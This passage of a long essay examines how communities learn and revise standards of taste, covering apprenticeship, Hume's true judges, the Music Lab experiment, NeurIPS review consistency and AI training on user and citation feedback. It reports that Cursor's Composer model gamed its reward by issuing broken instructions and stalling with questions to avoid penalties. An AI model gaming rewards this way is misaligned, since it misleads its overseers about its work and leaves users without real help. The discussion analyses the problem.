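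On this view, learning a standard and changing it are one process, because an apprentice gains the standing to alter the old standard during the same years he spends learning it. This partly answers the question, left open by MacIntyre, of when a pupil has deferred for long enough. In the tailors' shops the time differed from task to task, and an apprentice could be trusted to judge hems long before anyone would listen to him about cutting.

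But the closer fit would spread in the same way whether it was an improvement or only a fashion. Lave and Wenger explain how a change can take hold, but not what would make it an improvement.

### Why try to acquire a taste one does not have?

A beginner who can't yet appreciate a practice seems to have no good reason to take it up. Someone who still has to learn to love Bartók's quartets, for example, can't be motivated by the pleasure of hearing them, because she doesn't feel it yet. The philosopher Agnes Callard discusses this problem in *Aspiration* (2018).

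Callard gives the example of a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to value classical music more than she does. Callard says that the student acts on a *proleptic* reason, meaning one that anticipates a value she does not fully have yet. This reason combines a motive she can feel now, such as the grade or a wish to be like a friend who loves music, with the value of music itself, which she grasps only dimly. She is not just finding out whether she likes the music, because then a few dull weeks would be a good reason to stop. She might work for a good grade, but she would be disappointed if that were all she got.

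Unlike MacIntyre's seven-year-old, who plays chess for candy, the student knows that her present motive is inadequate and expects a better one to replace it. Callard also distinguishes aspiration from ambition, in which a person pursues something, such as wealth, whose value she believes she already understands.

Callard shows that it can be rational to pursue a value before grasping it. Participation makes such aspiration easier, because a tailor's apprentice can do useful work while he has only a dim idea of what makes a jacket good, and the people around him show him what it is like to care about making a good one. But a follower of a fraudulent guru can reason the same way, expecting to understand later and dismissing her doubts as a beginner's blindness, so a beginner still has to decide whom to trust.

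Callard's student is also trying to acquire a value that other people already have, but a composer trying to create a kind of music that nobody has heard cannot turn for guidance to anyone who already appreciates it.

### Power, teaching and new ideas

Lave and Wenger knew that people with power can keep newcomers out, as the butchers' case shows. Alessia Contu and Hugh Willmott argued in 2003 that later writers, especially on management, had mostly dropped this part of the theory. Those writers presented communities of practice as harmonious groups that a company could encourage to share knowledge. Contu and Willmott wanted researchers to ask who controls access to the work and whose version of good work counts.

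This matters especially for open-ended standards. If a master gives low marks to an apprentice's closer-fitting jackets, he may be defending a standard or protecting his business, and the apprentice may be unable to tell which.

Alison Fuller, Lorna Unwin and two colleagues made a broader criticism of Lave and Wenger's theory in 2005, drawing on studies of steel-industry apprentices and schoolteachers. They thought the theory was still valuable but fitted modern workplaces badly. In their view, Lave and Wenger had concentrated on novices and said little about how experienced workers keep learning. They had also played down formal teaching too quickly, since a college course can give an apprentice ideas that nobody in his workshop has.

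The evidence on teaching is mixed. Two chief quartermasters told the researcher Edwin Hutchins that they preferred recruits with no schooling in the job, because such recruits had no bad habits to break. But in Morgan and colleagues' toolmaking experiment, students did much better with a tutor who could talk to them than when they only watched.

The theory is weakest on where new ideas come from. Yrjö Engeström and Reijo Miettinen objected in 1999 that it mostly describes learners progressing from novice to master, and seldom describes them questioning authority or starting something new. Lave and Wenger could reply that every generation brings change as newcomers replace their masters. But replacement alone does not explain why one apprentice's odd jacket becomes the new fashion while another's does not. It also does not easily account for someone like Rembrandt, who changed his art during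 his own career.

### Collins on machines and socialisation

If people learn standards by joining a community, a machine that has never joined one should be at a disadvantage. Collins has argued this for decades. He holds that people acquire collective tacit knowledge through socialisation, which means living or training among people who already have it.

In 1998 Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch divided human actions into two kinds. People carry out a *mimeomorphic* action, such as a military salute, by making the same movements each time. A *polimorphic* action, such as a greeting, has to change with the social situation. Someone who greets a grieving widow exactly as he greeted his friends in the bar may seem hostile or mad. A machine can reproduce a salute by copying the movements, but greeting people properly requires knowing what counts as a greeting in each situation.

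Sewing a straight seam is roughly mimeomorphic, because a tailor does it in much the same way every time. Making a jacket that looks respectable at a funeral is polimorphic, because what looks respectable keeps changing. Open-ended standards mostly govern polimorphic work.

Language models have made the distinction less useful for marking what machines can't do, since they can write a suitable greeting to a widow or to a friend. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) accepts that they come closer to reproducing socialisation than any earlier AI. Programmers used to write rules taken from experts into programs, which went out of date as society changed. A model that learns from the internet can, in principle, keep up.

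Collins's objection now concerns where models get their knowledge. Children first learn spoken language and basic moral ideas in a family. They learn to read and write at school, and some later learn a specialism through higher education or an apprenticeship. A language model starts partway through the school years and takes in the whole internet at once. Families and research groups limit what newcomers encounter, and Collins thinks this is how newcomers come to see the world as stable. He imagines a newborn who can read and who learns about the world only from the internet. He thinks this child, though conscious, would form no stable picture of the world.

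Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that scientists at a research frontier settle what to take seriously mostly by talking in small groups, which models can't join, and that written accounts come later. Collins once asked physicists who study gravitational waves about a competently written paper that attacked their usual method. Nobody had given them written rules for judging such a paper, but they chose to ignore it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and the paper's style and hostility to relativity struck them as typical of cranks.

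Collins and Thorne grant that a model might reach the same verdict from patterns in published text, but they point out that those patterns would count against every new idea, including the good ones. This is a serious problem for a machine that is supposed to revise a standard. Physicists have a similar problem, since an unknown author with a brilliant idea would fail several of their tests too. One physicist said he knew he might be missing "an unknown Einstein". Collins and Thorne say that a physicist, unlike the model, knows when to give a wild idea a brief hearing, especially if it comes from someone who has earned respect.

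### What text can teach

One could reply to Collins that models have already absorbed a great deal of social knowledge from text. Spangher and colleagues' model predicted readers' votes on stories better than written criteria could, and trained writers often preferred imitations by Chakrabarty and colleagues' fine-tuned model to passages by their peers, though neither model had belonged to a community of writers. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares such models to writing, print and markets, because they let people find and reorganise information that other people created. On this view, a model, like a library, can contain a community's knowledge without being a member of it.

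Collins's own career gives the reply some support. He spent decades among gravitational wave physicists and learned to discuss their work as they did, although he never did any of it. *Expertise revisited I* (2016) describes how he came to call this ability *interactional expertise*. He twice passed convincingly as one of the physicists in the Imitation Game, a test in which a judge questions a real expert and a pretender. If someone can learn to judge physics through talk alone, practical work is less necessary than MacIntyre or Lave and Wenger thought, and it isn't obvious why they couldn't learn much of the same from text.

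This argument has two difficulties. Collins was physically present in the physicists' world, so he did not learn through talk alone. *Expertise revisited I* recommends that research start from the hypothesis that people must be physically immersed in a practice before they can be immersed in its language, and try to disprove it. Collins and Thorne add that even Collins lacked a general apprenticeship in physics, and that a model admitted to the physicists' conversations would lack one too.

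Collins and Thorne also used a puzzle to try to show the limits of text. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three boxes. One contains a car and the other two contain goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching wins the car two times in three. Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse, when a goat may be worth more than a car, and asked 20 language models whether the contestant should switch. All 20 answered yes. All ten people whose answers they counted considered that the contestant might prefer a goat.

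The contrast is striking, but the test was small. It was also run in April 2025, so newer models may do better. Collins and Thorne had explained the standard solution to the human participants beforehand, which may have led the participants to look for a twist. The researchers discarded four of the 14 replies, two of them for giving no reasons.

They predict that models will solve the puzzle once people have written about it, and that this will show only that the text has changed. By that reasoning, a later success on the same puzzle can't count against their view, so a fair test needs a new puzzle each time. They report one such case, in which Collins told ChatGPT that the goats had defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled the new clue perfectly, and they write that how it did so "remains a puzzle".

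In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) loaded customised versions of ChatGPT with papers from viXra, an online archive of fringe physics. They concluded that language models are open to manipulation and cannot replace expert judgment. However, they also wrote instructions for how the models should use the papers, so the models may partly have been following those instructions. An experienced physicist given the same papers would probably have objected to them.

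*More problems of large language models in comparison with human knowledge* (2026) sorts models' failures into 13 kinds and traces them mainly to the models' sources of information. Cardiff Met's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) calls one of these failures a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not the model has a reliable basis. The researchers argue that people learn in classrooms when to admit that they don't know.

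### A code editor that learns from its users

Some models now get a limited form of feedback from working life. Cursor is a program for writing software, and its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. The programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key or ignore it and keep typing. According to Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the model behind Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor uses the responses to retrain it in a repeating cycle:

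1. Release the current version to users.
2. Record which suggestions they accept and which they reject.
3. Adjust the model so that suggestions like the accepted ones become more likely and suggestions like the rejected ones less likely.
4. Release the adjusted version and begin again.

After releasing a version, Cursor takes one and a half to two hours to collect the data for the next step. It releases versions this often because the training method needs responses to the current model's suggestions, and responses to an earlier version's are no longer quite right.

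The training method needs a reward for each outcome. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns .75, a rejected one costs .25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance that the user will accept is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

.75p − .25(1 − p) = p − .25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when the user has a better than one in four chance of accepting it, so the model does best by making suggestions only in those cases. The real reward also depends on other factors, such as the size of the edit.

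The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the two models were used equally, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion. That is a useful skill, which apprentices also have to learn, but it is different from writing better code.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. By Cursor's own figures, from a comparison with real users, edits by the retrained model were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

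Composer also learned to earn reward without doing the work. To read a file or run a command, it must issue a correctly formatted instruction. Engineers had been discarding examples with invalid instructions, so the model learned to issue broken ones on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, as a nervous apprentice might, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed both habits and changed the training to remove the incentive.

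### The model and the apprentice

Here is how Cursor's models compare with one of Lave's tailors:

| Feature | Tailor's apprentice | Cursor's models |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Sees every stage of the work and hears the talk around it | Receive the code and users' responses, but not most of what programmers say to one another |
| Acceptance | A master takes him on | The company releases them, and users choose whether to use them |
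| Stakes | Can spoil cloth and lose his master's trust | Can damage real code, but users bear the cost |
| Responsibility | Moves from hems to sewing to cutting | Do the same kind of task in each version until the company assigns another |
| Correction | Masters and other apprentices can show him what is wrong | Accepted or rejected suggestions, edits kept or removed, and users' replies |
| Judges | Mostly masters and customers | Anyone who uses the program, including beginners |
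| Displacement | Becomes a master and trains others | A newer version replaces the old one |

The models most resemble an apprentice in the first stage of training. They do a small part of the work on a real product, and people who want that work done well respond to what they do. They also get far more practice than an apprentice. A tailor's apprentice might hem a few thousand cuffs in five years, while Tab handles that many requests in about a second.

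They fall furthest short on responsibility. Cursor has moved from single edits to longer tasks, but its engineers chose to do this and trained a different model for it. They did not give the Tab model more responsibility because it had done well. Tab also has nothing like what Callard calls aspiration. An aspiring programmer can suspect that her present idea of good code is too crude and try to improve it. Training pushes Tab towards whatever the reward measures, and someone at Cursor has to notice when the reward is wrong.

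The models can follow some changes in a standard. If programmers began to prefer a plainer style, they would accept different suggestions, and the models could start to adapt within hours. The models might also affect the standard, because accepted suggestions become part of the code that other programmers read and copy. But a programmer who presses Tab to accept a suggestion, like a rater who marks a preference, doesn't say why. She may just be tired and think the suggestion is good enough.

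The reward also favours suggestions that most programmers accept. Suppose Tab could suggest an unusual solution that only the best tenth of programmers would accept. In Jain's example, the average reward for showing it is .1 − .25, or −.15, so training discourages Tab from showing it. Tab might still learn to show it to the best programmers if it could recognise them from their code, and Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring models for particular organisations. Apart from such cases, the remaining nine-tenths will seldom see the suggestion and will have little chance to learn what is good about it.

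## Treating the community's verdict as the standard

A programmer who accepts one of Tab's suggestions is in effect voting for it, and Cursor trains the model on enormous numbers of these votes. Prizes, sales and citations are votes too. Votes cost little to collect because communities produce them anyway, and they cover far more work than anyone could pay experts to correct. Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria capture community votes less well than they capture experts' selections, which is a reason to learn from the votes directly. But the total is worth learning from only if the voters can judge the work and vote independently.

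### Hume's true judges

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), tried to settle whose verdict counts. He began with two common opinions that conflict, that all tastes are equally right because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, and that a reader who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal is wrong. Hume thought that certain qualities in a work are naturally fitted to please people, but that a person may be in no state to respond to them, just as a man with a fever is in no state to judge wine.

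Hume therefore gave authority to a few "true judges". They have good sense and delicate taste, have practised judging the art in question, have compared many works of different quality, and are free of prejudice. Their joint verdict, he wrote, is "the true standard of taste and beauty".

Hume used "delicacy" to mean the ability to detect small ingredients in a mixture, and he illustrated it with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

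True judges can disagree about some things. Hume suggested that a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and he thought no standard could decide between such preferences. A learner therefore has no joint verdict to acquire on those questions.

### Finding good judges without already knowing good work

If good work is whatever good judges approve, and good judges are the people who approve good work, the definitions are circular and don't help anyone identify good work or good judges. Hume saw this problem and asked of good judges, "By what marks are they to be known?" He replied that this is a question of fact. People can find out whether a critic has read much poetry, whether he has read this poem more than once, and whether the poet is his friend, all without deciding whether the poem is good.

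The wine story is meant to show that there is also independent evidence of delicacy. The key proved that the kinsmen could taste leather and iron, whether or not they were right to call the wine good. Their palates could therefore be tested without assuming the verdict that the test was supposed to support.

Hume uses the general rules of art to settle disputes about poems, which can't be emptied like the wine cask in his story to find the key that proved the tasters right. Suppose a critic is unmoved by a passage that others admire. They can show him the same quality in a stronger form, in a poem he already loves, and then point to where it occurs in the passage. If he has to admit it is there, he should conclude that he missed it. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume’s Standard of Taste* finds two standards in Hume's essay, the general rules and the joint verdict of the true judges,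 and examines how they fit together.

The reply works better for some of the marks than for others. A critic's friendships are easy to check. But Hume also requires a judge to have compared ordinary works with excellent ones, and he says the best way to establish someone's delicacy is to appeal to models that many nations and ages have approved. We can't apply either test without already having a list of good works.

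Hume could get such a list without asking his judges. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later. Authority or prejudice can make a bad poet fashionable for a time, but foreigners and later generations don't share the prejudice. Critics can therefore be tested on Homer first and trusted with new poems afterwards. This avoids the circularity, but a critic who judges Homer well may still fail to recognise excellence in a poem unlike any before it.

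Hume allowed critics to correct their rules. He argued that if readers enjoy a feature of Ariosto's poetry that counts as a fault under the rules, the rules are wrong. But he thought the principles behind the rules were nearly the same in all people at all times. On his account, critics discover what was always suited to please, unlike MacIntyre's painters, who changed the purpose of painting.

### Eight histories of the same 48 songs

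Hume noticed that admiration for a real poet spreads because each convert wins over others, and he expected this to favour genius in the long run. Salganik, Dodds and Watts's Music Lab experiment, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), tested what happens when people can see one another's choices.

They built a website where 14,341 people, recruited mostly through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. In each of two experiments, the website randomly assigned visitors to an independent group of about 1,400 or to one of eight "worlds" of about 700. The independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. Visitors to a world also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every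 world, so the songs' popularity developed separately in each one.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's success by its share of all downloads in its world. They measured its unpredictability by averaging the difference in its share between every pair of worlds. If a song took 2% of downloads in one world, 5% in a second and 11% in a third, the differences would be 3, 9 and 6 points, and the average 6. For comparison, they split the independent group in half at random 1,000 times and measured the differences between the halves.

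A song's share of downloads differed more between worlds than between the halves of the independent group. Downloads were also more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, so the hits were bigger and the failures worse. Both effects were larger in the second experiment, where the website listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid as it had in the first.

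Salganik and colleagues treated a song's share in the independent group as its quality. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reported similar results with 2,930 new participants whose backgrounds and tastes were quite different. In the experiment described in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), false information about popularity weakened the connection between a song's appeal and its success, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

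Hume could object that these visitors were not true judges, and that an experiment lasting under three months is too short to count as a test of time. Trained musicians might have paid less attention to the download counts. But marketing and reviews probably make social influence stronger in real markets than it was on the website, as Salganik and colleagues point out.

The results give reason to be cautious about treating consensus as evidence of quality. Visitors to each world appeared to agree about which songs were good, and agreed more than people who chose independently. An engineer with only one world's download counts could train a reward model that made accurate predictions for that world, but couldn't tell how many of the hits would have failed in another. The same problem arises with real communities, because each has only one history to learn from.

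### Two committees reviewing the same papers

Reviewers for an academic conference are closer to Hume's judges, since they have practice in the field. In 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%.

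This sounds tolerable until one remembers that both committees rejected most papers. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time. These figures imply the following division:

| Outcome | Papers | Expected if each committee had accepted the same share at random |
|---|---|---|
| Both accepted | 99 | 46 |
| One accepted, one rejected | 203 | 310 |
| Both rejected | 580 | 527 |

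The committees agreed on twice as many acceptances as a lottery would produce, so their judgments had something in common. Yet about half the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its reviews again. A smaller experiment in 2014 had a similar result, and analysis of the 2021 data suggests that accepting fewer papers would make the choice even more arbitrary.

In a companion survey, co-authors often disagreed even about the quality of their own joint work. NeurIPS's *How do Authors’ Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors’ Perceptions* concludes that assessing papers may have "no objectively right answer". The disagreement alone doesn't establish that, because two committees that applied the same standard carelessly would also disagree.

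Adding judges reduces the effect of individual carelessness, but it doesn't help when judges copy one another. Suppose each reader has a 60% chance of picking the better of two papers. If 101 readers decide independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 98 of them instead follow the majority of the first three, the chance is only about 65%, although the final vote may look unanimous.

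Citations reflect both independent judgment and the influence of earlier citations. When a paper has 200 citations, researchers have decided many separate times that it was worth mentioning, so one careless reader matters little. But researchers also find papers through other people's citations, and they can usually see the citation count before they decide what to read.

### A judge trained on citations

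Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained language models on this signal. They cite Hume's joint verdict in support, and they define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose research ideas with the potential for long-term impact. A paper's impact is the number of citations it can expect in each year after publication, added up over all future years:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

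Here cₜ(p) is the number of new citations that paper p receives in year t. If one paper received two citations every year forever and another received one, both sums would be infinite. Tong and colleagues therefore compare the running totals and count the first paper as better because its total ends up permanently ahead.

They call their method reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). It starts with pairs of papers from the same subfield and a similar date. Matching by subfield and date stops a model from succeeding just by picking older papers or papers in crowded fields, which collect more citations. They kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. From 2.1 million papers published through 2024, this gave 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

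The judge is a language model that receives both titles, abstracts and publication dates, writes out some reasoning and then names the paper it expects to have more citations. Training works in four steps:

1. Have the model answer the same question eight times.
2. Give each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0.
3. Subtract the average reward of the eight answers from each reward and divide by their standard deviation.
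4. Make answers with positive results more likely and answers with negative results less likely, with the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model.

If six of the eight answers are correct, the average is .75 and the standard deviation is about .43. Each correct answer then gets +.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the differences from the average are zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. The reward depends only on the final choice, so the model can develop any reasoning that predicts the count.

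### How far the judge's accuracy carries over

These are the results for the judge built on Qwen3-30B, an open model with about 30 billion adjustable numbers:

| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, for papers kept out of training | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, for papers published in 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
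| Online attention, from news and social media to patents | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, for biology papers | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

A prediction counts as correct only if the model picks the right paper in both orderings of the pair, so random guessing would score 25%. The smallest model Tong and colleagues trained rose from 5.3%, far below guessing, to 61.9%, so part of its gain must have come from learning to give usable answers that didn't depend on the order. Some of the larger model's gain could have the same cause.

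The trained 30B judge was about level with GPT-5.4, which scored 81.6% on the first test without special training. Larger models and more data both helped. The test pairs were fairly clear cases, though, because the winner had at least twice as many citations as the loser and at least 32 more.

Memory cannot explain the result for 2025, because accuracy still rose from 69.6% to 81.4% on papers that appeared from September to December, after the original model's release. But Tong and colleagues counted those citations in July 2026, when even the oldest papers from 2025 had been out for less than 19 months. The test shows that the judge can predict early popularity a year or so after its training data ends. Measuring long-term impact, which they set out to capture, will take longer.

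Training transferred to other fields, but the gains were smaller. A version of the 30B judge trained only on computer science improved from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics, while the judge trained on every field reached 81.2%. The gain in biology was nine pairs out of 160.

The high score on peer review comes from a test in which Tong and colleagues compared only the top and bottom tenth of each year's submissions by average score, after removing papers whose reviewers were unsure or disagreed. The median gap was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale, and NeurIPS's committees would probably have agreed about most of these pairs too. The result doesn't show how the judge would handle papers on which the committees split, where taste matters most.

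Tong and colleagues see the result for online attention as evidence that the judge learned something general about scientific value. But they acknowledge that attention is not the same as value, and the judge predicted attention at least as well as it predicted citations. It could have done well on both tests by learning which topics and claims get people talking.

They tried to exclude simpler explanations with two controls. The first used 541 pairs of papers linked to the same computer scientist, from the same quarter and subfield, so a famous author or university could not decide the comparison. The second used 245 pairs on closely related topics, which they found with a program that measures similarity of meaning. Training still raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points in the two main models. This is good evidence that the judge learned more than who is famous and what is broadly fashionable.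 It could still have learned how a popular abstract is written. When Spangher and colleagues removed features they considered irrelevant from their own citation model, its accuracy fell noticeably.

### An idea generator rewarded by win rate

Tong and colleagues define taste as the ability both to recognise promising papers and to propose ideas. To teach a model the second skill, they gave it the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and asked for the title and abstract of a follow-up study. The model wrote eight proposals for each paper. A smaller version of the citation judge, with 4 billion parameters, then compared all 28 pairs of proposals, and each proposal's reward was its win rate. A proposal that won five of its seven comparisons earned 5/7, or about .71.

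After training on 4,000 papers, the larger of two idea generators beat its untrained version in 81.5% of contests on 200 new papers from the same months and 83.0% on 200 papers from later in the year. Training raised its average win rate against GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro from 30.3% to 54.2%, though it still lost most contests against Gemini.

Much of this improvement did not depend on citations. When Tong and colleagues used the same small judge *before* its citation training to supply the rewards, the resulting generator won 73.0% of its contests on the first set of papers and 70.5% on the second. Those rates are 23 and 20.5 points above an even 50%, out of total gains of 31.5 and 33 points.

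The reason may be that language models also picked the winners. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro voted on which proposal would receive more citations, the same question the reward model had answered during training. Training against any language model judge might teach the generator to write abstracts that other language models rate highly. Tong and colleagues checked the three models on pairs of real papers, and the majority vote was right 84.4% of the time. But the abstract of a real paper describes work that somebody did, whereas the generator can claim a striking result without obtaining it, and it was trained against a judge that saw only the abstract.

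Tong and colleagues acknowledge that no scientist rated the proposals, that nobody carried them out, and that titles and abstracts show only a narrow part of research. A mathematician who read only abstracts could learn which theorems excite people, but she would never find a gap in a proof or notice that a short argument could replace a long one.

### A verdict that nothing can contradict

Tong and colleagues define the better paper as the one with more citations, so a judge that predicts the counts perfectly has perfect judgment by definition. If researchers neglect a good idea, the judge is right, by this definition, to rate it low. A citation that attacks a paper counts as much as one that builds on it. Citations also aren't weighted by whether the citing author has Hume's five marks, so a careless author's citation counts as much as an expert's.

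The infinite sum addresses this only slightly. If scientists ignored a paper for forty years and then cited it constantly, it would count as good all along, much as Hume trusted posterity to correct a fashion. But a model can learn only from existing citations. While the paper is neglected, it is the worse of its pair in the training data, so the judge learns to rate similar papers lower. Tong and colleagues mention delayed recognition as a limitation and suggest modelling how citations develop over time. Even with that change, there would be no way to describe a whole community as permanently mistaken.

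A successful citation judge could make the problem worse. If researchers used it to choose what to read, papers it ranked highly would gain readers and then citations, just as songs at the top of Music Lab's list gained downloads. Its predictions would become more accurate, but citations would become weaker evidence of what researchers would have valued without it.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

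One alternative is to look at who agrees instead of how many. Li and colleagues (2025) also use the name RLCF, but for a different method connected with Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which users write notes that add context to posts and other users rate them. A note's success depends on good ratings from people who usually disagree with one another, so a large group cannot push a note through alone.

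Applied to the two schools of novelists, 60 of whom favoured plot and 40 voice, such a rule could reverse the result of an ordinary vote. Suppose each novelist says whether two new stories are good:

| Story | Approved by the plot school (60) | Approved by the voice school (40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 6 | 63 |
| B | 36 | 24 | 60 |

Story A wins the vote, but Story B would win if the two schools had equal weight. In each school, 60% approve of B, while 95% of one school and 15% of the other approve of A.

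Agreement between opposing schools is harder to explain by loyalty or by copying within one group, so it is better evidence than the same amount of approval from one school. It also comes closer to meeting Hume's demand for unprejudiced judges, without anyone having to identify one. However, both schools may share a blind spot. Requiring such agreement also favours work that offends nobody, which is reasonable for a factual note but less so for a novel. It would also exclude a new style that had so far won over only one school.

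### Letting the work's later results decide

In some kinds of work, the results show who was right. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) define taste as the ability to make good decisions early in a long task, before their consequences are visible. They study AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks such as repairing software or running machine-learning experiments.

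Suppose two agents start repairing a program in the same way, but then one patches the function that crashed and the other rewrites the code that feeds it bad data. If only the second repair passes the tests, Pan and colleagues label rewriting as the better direction. They then show another model only the record up to where the two attempts diverged and ask which direction to take. They also collect cases in which a single agent chose a wrong approach, ran into a failure and recovered by trying a different one.

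Their benchmark, Taste-Bench, contains 502 such questions and is separate from Wu and colleagues' TasteBench despite the similar name. A model again has to answer correctly in both orders, so guessing scores 25%. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. Accuracy depended heavily on when the deciding evidence appeared. If a decisive fact was already in the record, the models averaged 62.3%, but if it emerged only after substantial further work, they averaged 21.0%. Allowing two of the models to reason for longer made almost no difference.

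The low scores may not all reflect poor judgment. When nothing in the record favours either direction, an expert would have to guess too, and a good decision can still turn out badly. Pan and colleagues tried to keep only cases where the outcome clearly followed from the decision. Two human reviewers checked a sample of 100 questions, and 170 of their 172 definite opinions agreed with the label. But they had seen summaries of what happened next, so they confirmed which direction had worked, not that a sensible person would have chosen it beforehand.

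Some of this judgment can be taught. Pan and colleagues told a model which direction had succeeded, had it write out reasoning that led there, and trained a copy of the model to produce the same reasoning without being told the answer. On software tasks it had not trained on, the copy's accuracy rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. They gave its advice to another agent working on 41 such tasks. The agent succeeded 14.6% of the time without advice, 33.7% with the copy's advice and 39.0% with advice that was always correct. The advice covered decisions that earlier attempts at the same tasks had revealed, so it would help less on a task that no agent had tried before.

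Unlike citations, this signal can contradict a community's judgment. If every experienced programmer would have patched the function but rewriting the code worked better, rewriting is still labelled the better choice. Pan and colleagues also cite research showing that people's judgments of ideas often reverse once the ideas are carried out. This is another reason to be cautious about the proposals in Tong and colleagues' study.

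Someone has to choose the test before the work begins. Pan and colleagues could use software tests and research scores because their tasks came with them, much as the surgeon in Miller's example can be measured by a death rate. The label rewards any repair that passes, including an ugly one that will cause problems for the next programmer.

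## How practitioners revise a standard, and what makes a revision right

A failed software test can show that most programmers were wrong about a repair, but no test could have shown painters in 1430 that a portrait ought to resemble its sitter. Painters who wanted to change the standard for portraits could offer only reasons and pictures, and anyone who disagreed could call the change a passing taste.

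### Four kinds of change

Suppose a mathematics journal accepts more long proofs this year than last. The editors may have learned that some good theorems have no short proof. The change is a *revision* if they can defend it to someone who still prefers short proofs, and a *fashion* if they are only copying editors they admire. In the Music Lab experiment, visitors who saw different download counts came to favour different songs. Similarly, a fashion for short proofs could have developed instead if a few prominent editors had favoured them at the start.

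The change may also be *noise*, which alters verdicts without changing the standard. Suppose the journal receives 100 long proofs a year, and accepted 30 last year and 38 this year. If every long proof had a constant 34% chance of acceptance, the difference between two years would have a standard deviation of √(2 × 100 × .34 × .66), or about 6.7. A difference of 8 or more in either direction would then occur about one time in four.

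Or the publisher may charge authors by the page and have told the editors to accept longer papers. This is *pressure* from money, and the wish for status can have the same effect. MacIntyre thought practices are always vulnerable to such pressure. Chess needs clubs and medicine needs hospitals, and these institutions have to raise money and hand out power and status. A practice cannot last long without them, so people who care about its internal goods depend on organisations that must pursue external ones. MacIntyre held that practitioners also need justice, courage and honesty to resist the corrupting power of institutions.

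People can adopt the same change for different reasons. Some painters may have followed Turner because they saw what he had discovered, and others because he was famous. A change that starts under pressure can also turn out well. If an insurer forces a hospital to publish its death rates, the surgeons may later find good reasons to go on publishing them. But people easily invent reasons for a fashion they already follow, so the reason for a change has to be a good one.

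### MacIntyre on crises in a tradition

MacIntyre gave his account of good reasons in a 1977 paper and in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988). A tradition of enquiry enters an *epistemological crisis* when its members can no longer make progress by their own standards. To end the crisis, they need new ideas that solve the problems the old ones could not and explain why the old ones failed. The new ideas must also keep enough of the tradition's shared beliefs that its members are still pursuing the same enquiry. *Staying Grounded* (Yoston, 2019) lists some of MacIntyre's examples, including Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, which resolved paradoxes in classical mechanics.

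Revising a standard differs from following fashion mainly because practitioners must explain what was wrong with the old standard. A designer who is tired of narrow lapels can drop them without explaining what was wrong with them. MacIntyre also allows that a tradition can lose to a rival, because its members may have to admit, by their own standards, that the rival explains their failure better than they can.

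Yoston objects that members of a tradition in crisis judge their success by the standards they inherited, and that those standards may have caused the crisis. If the members are inventive, they can escape each crisis, and every escape will make them trust the faulty standards more. Yoston concludes that such standards are conventions that keep the tradition going. The objection is weaker in physics than in fiction, because an experiment can contradict what every physicist expected.

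MacIntyre's account also does not fit some revisions well, because they did not begin with a failure. Seascape painters before Turner do not seem to have been stuck. Turner painted something people hadn't known they wanted, and older seascapes may have looked tame only in comparison with his.

### Gallie on rival heirs to one exemplar

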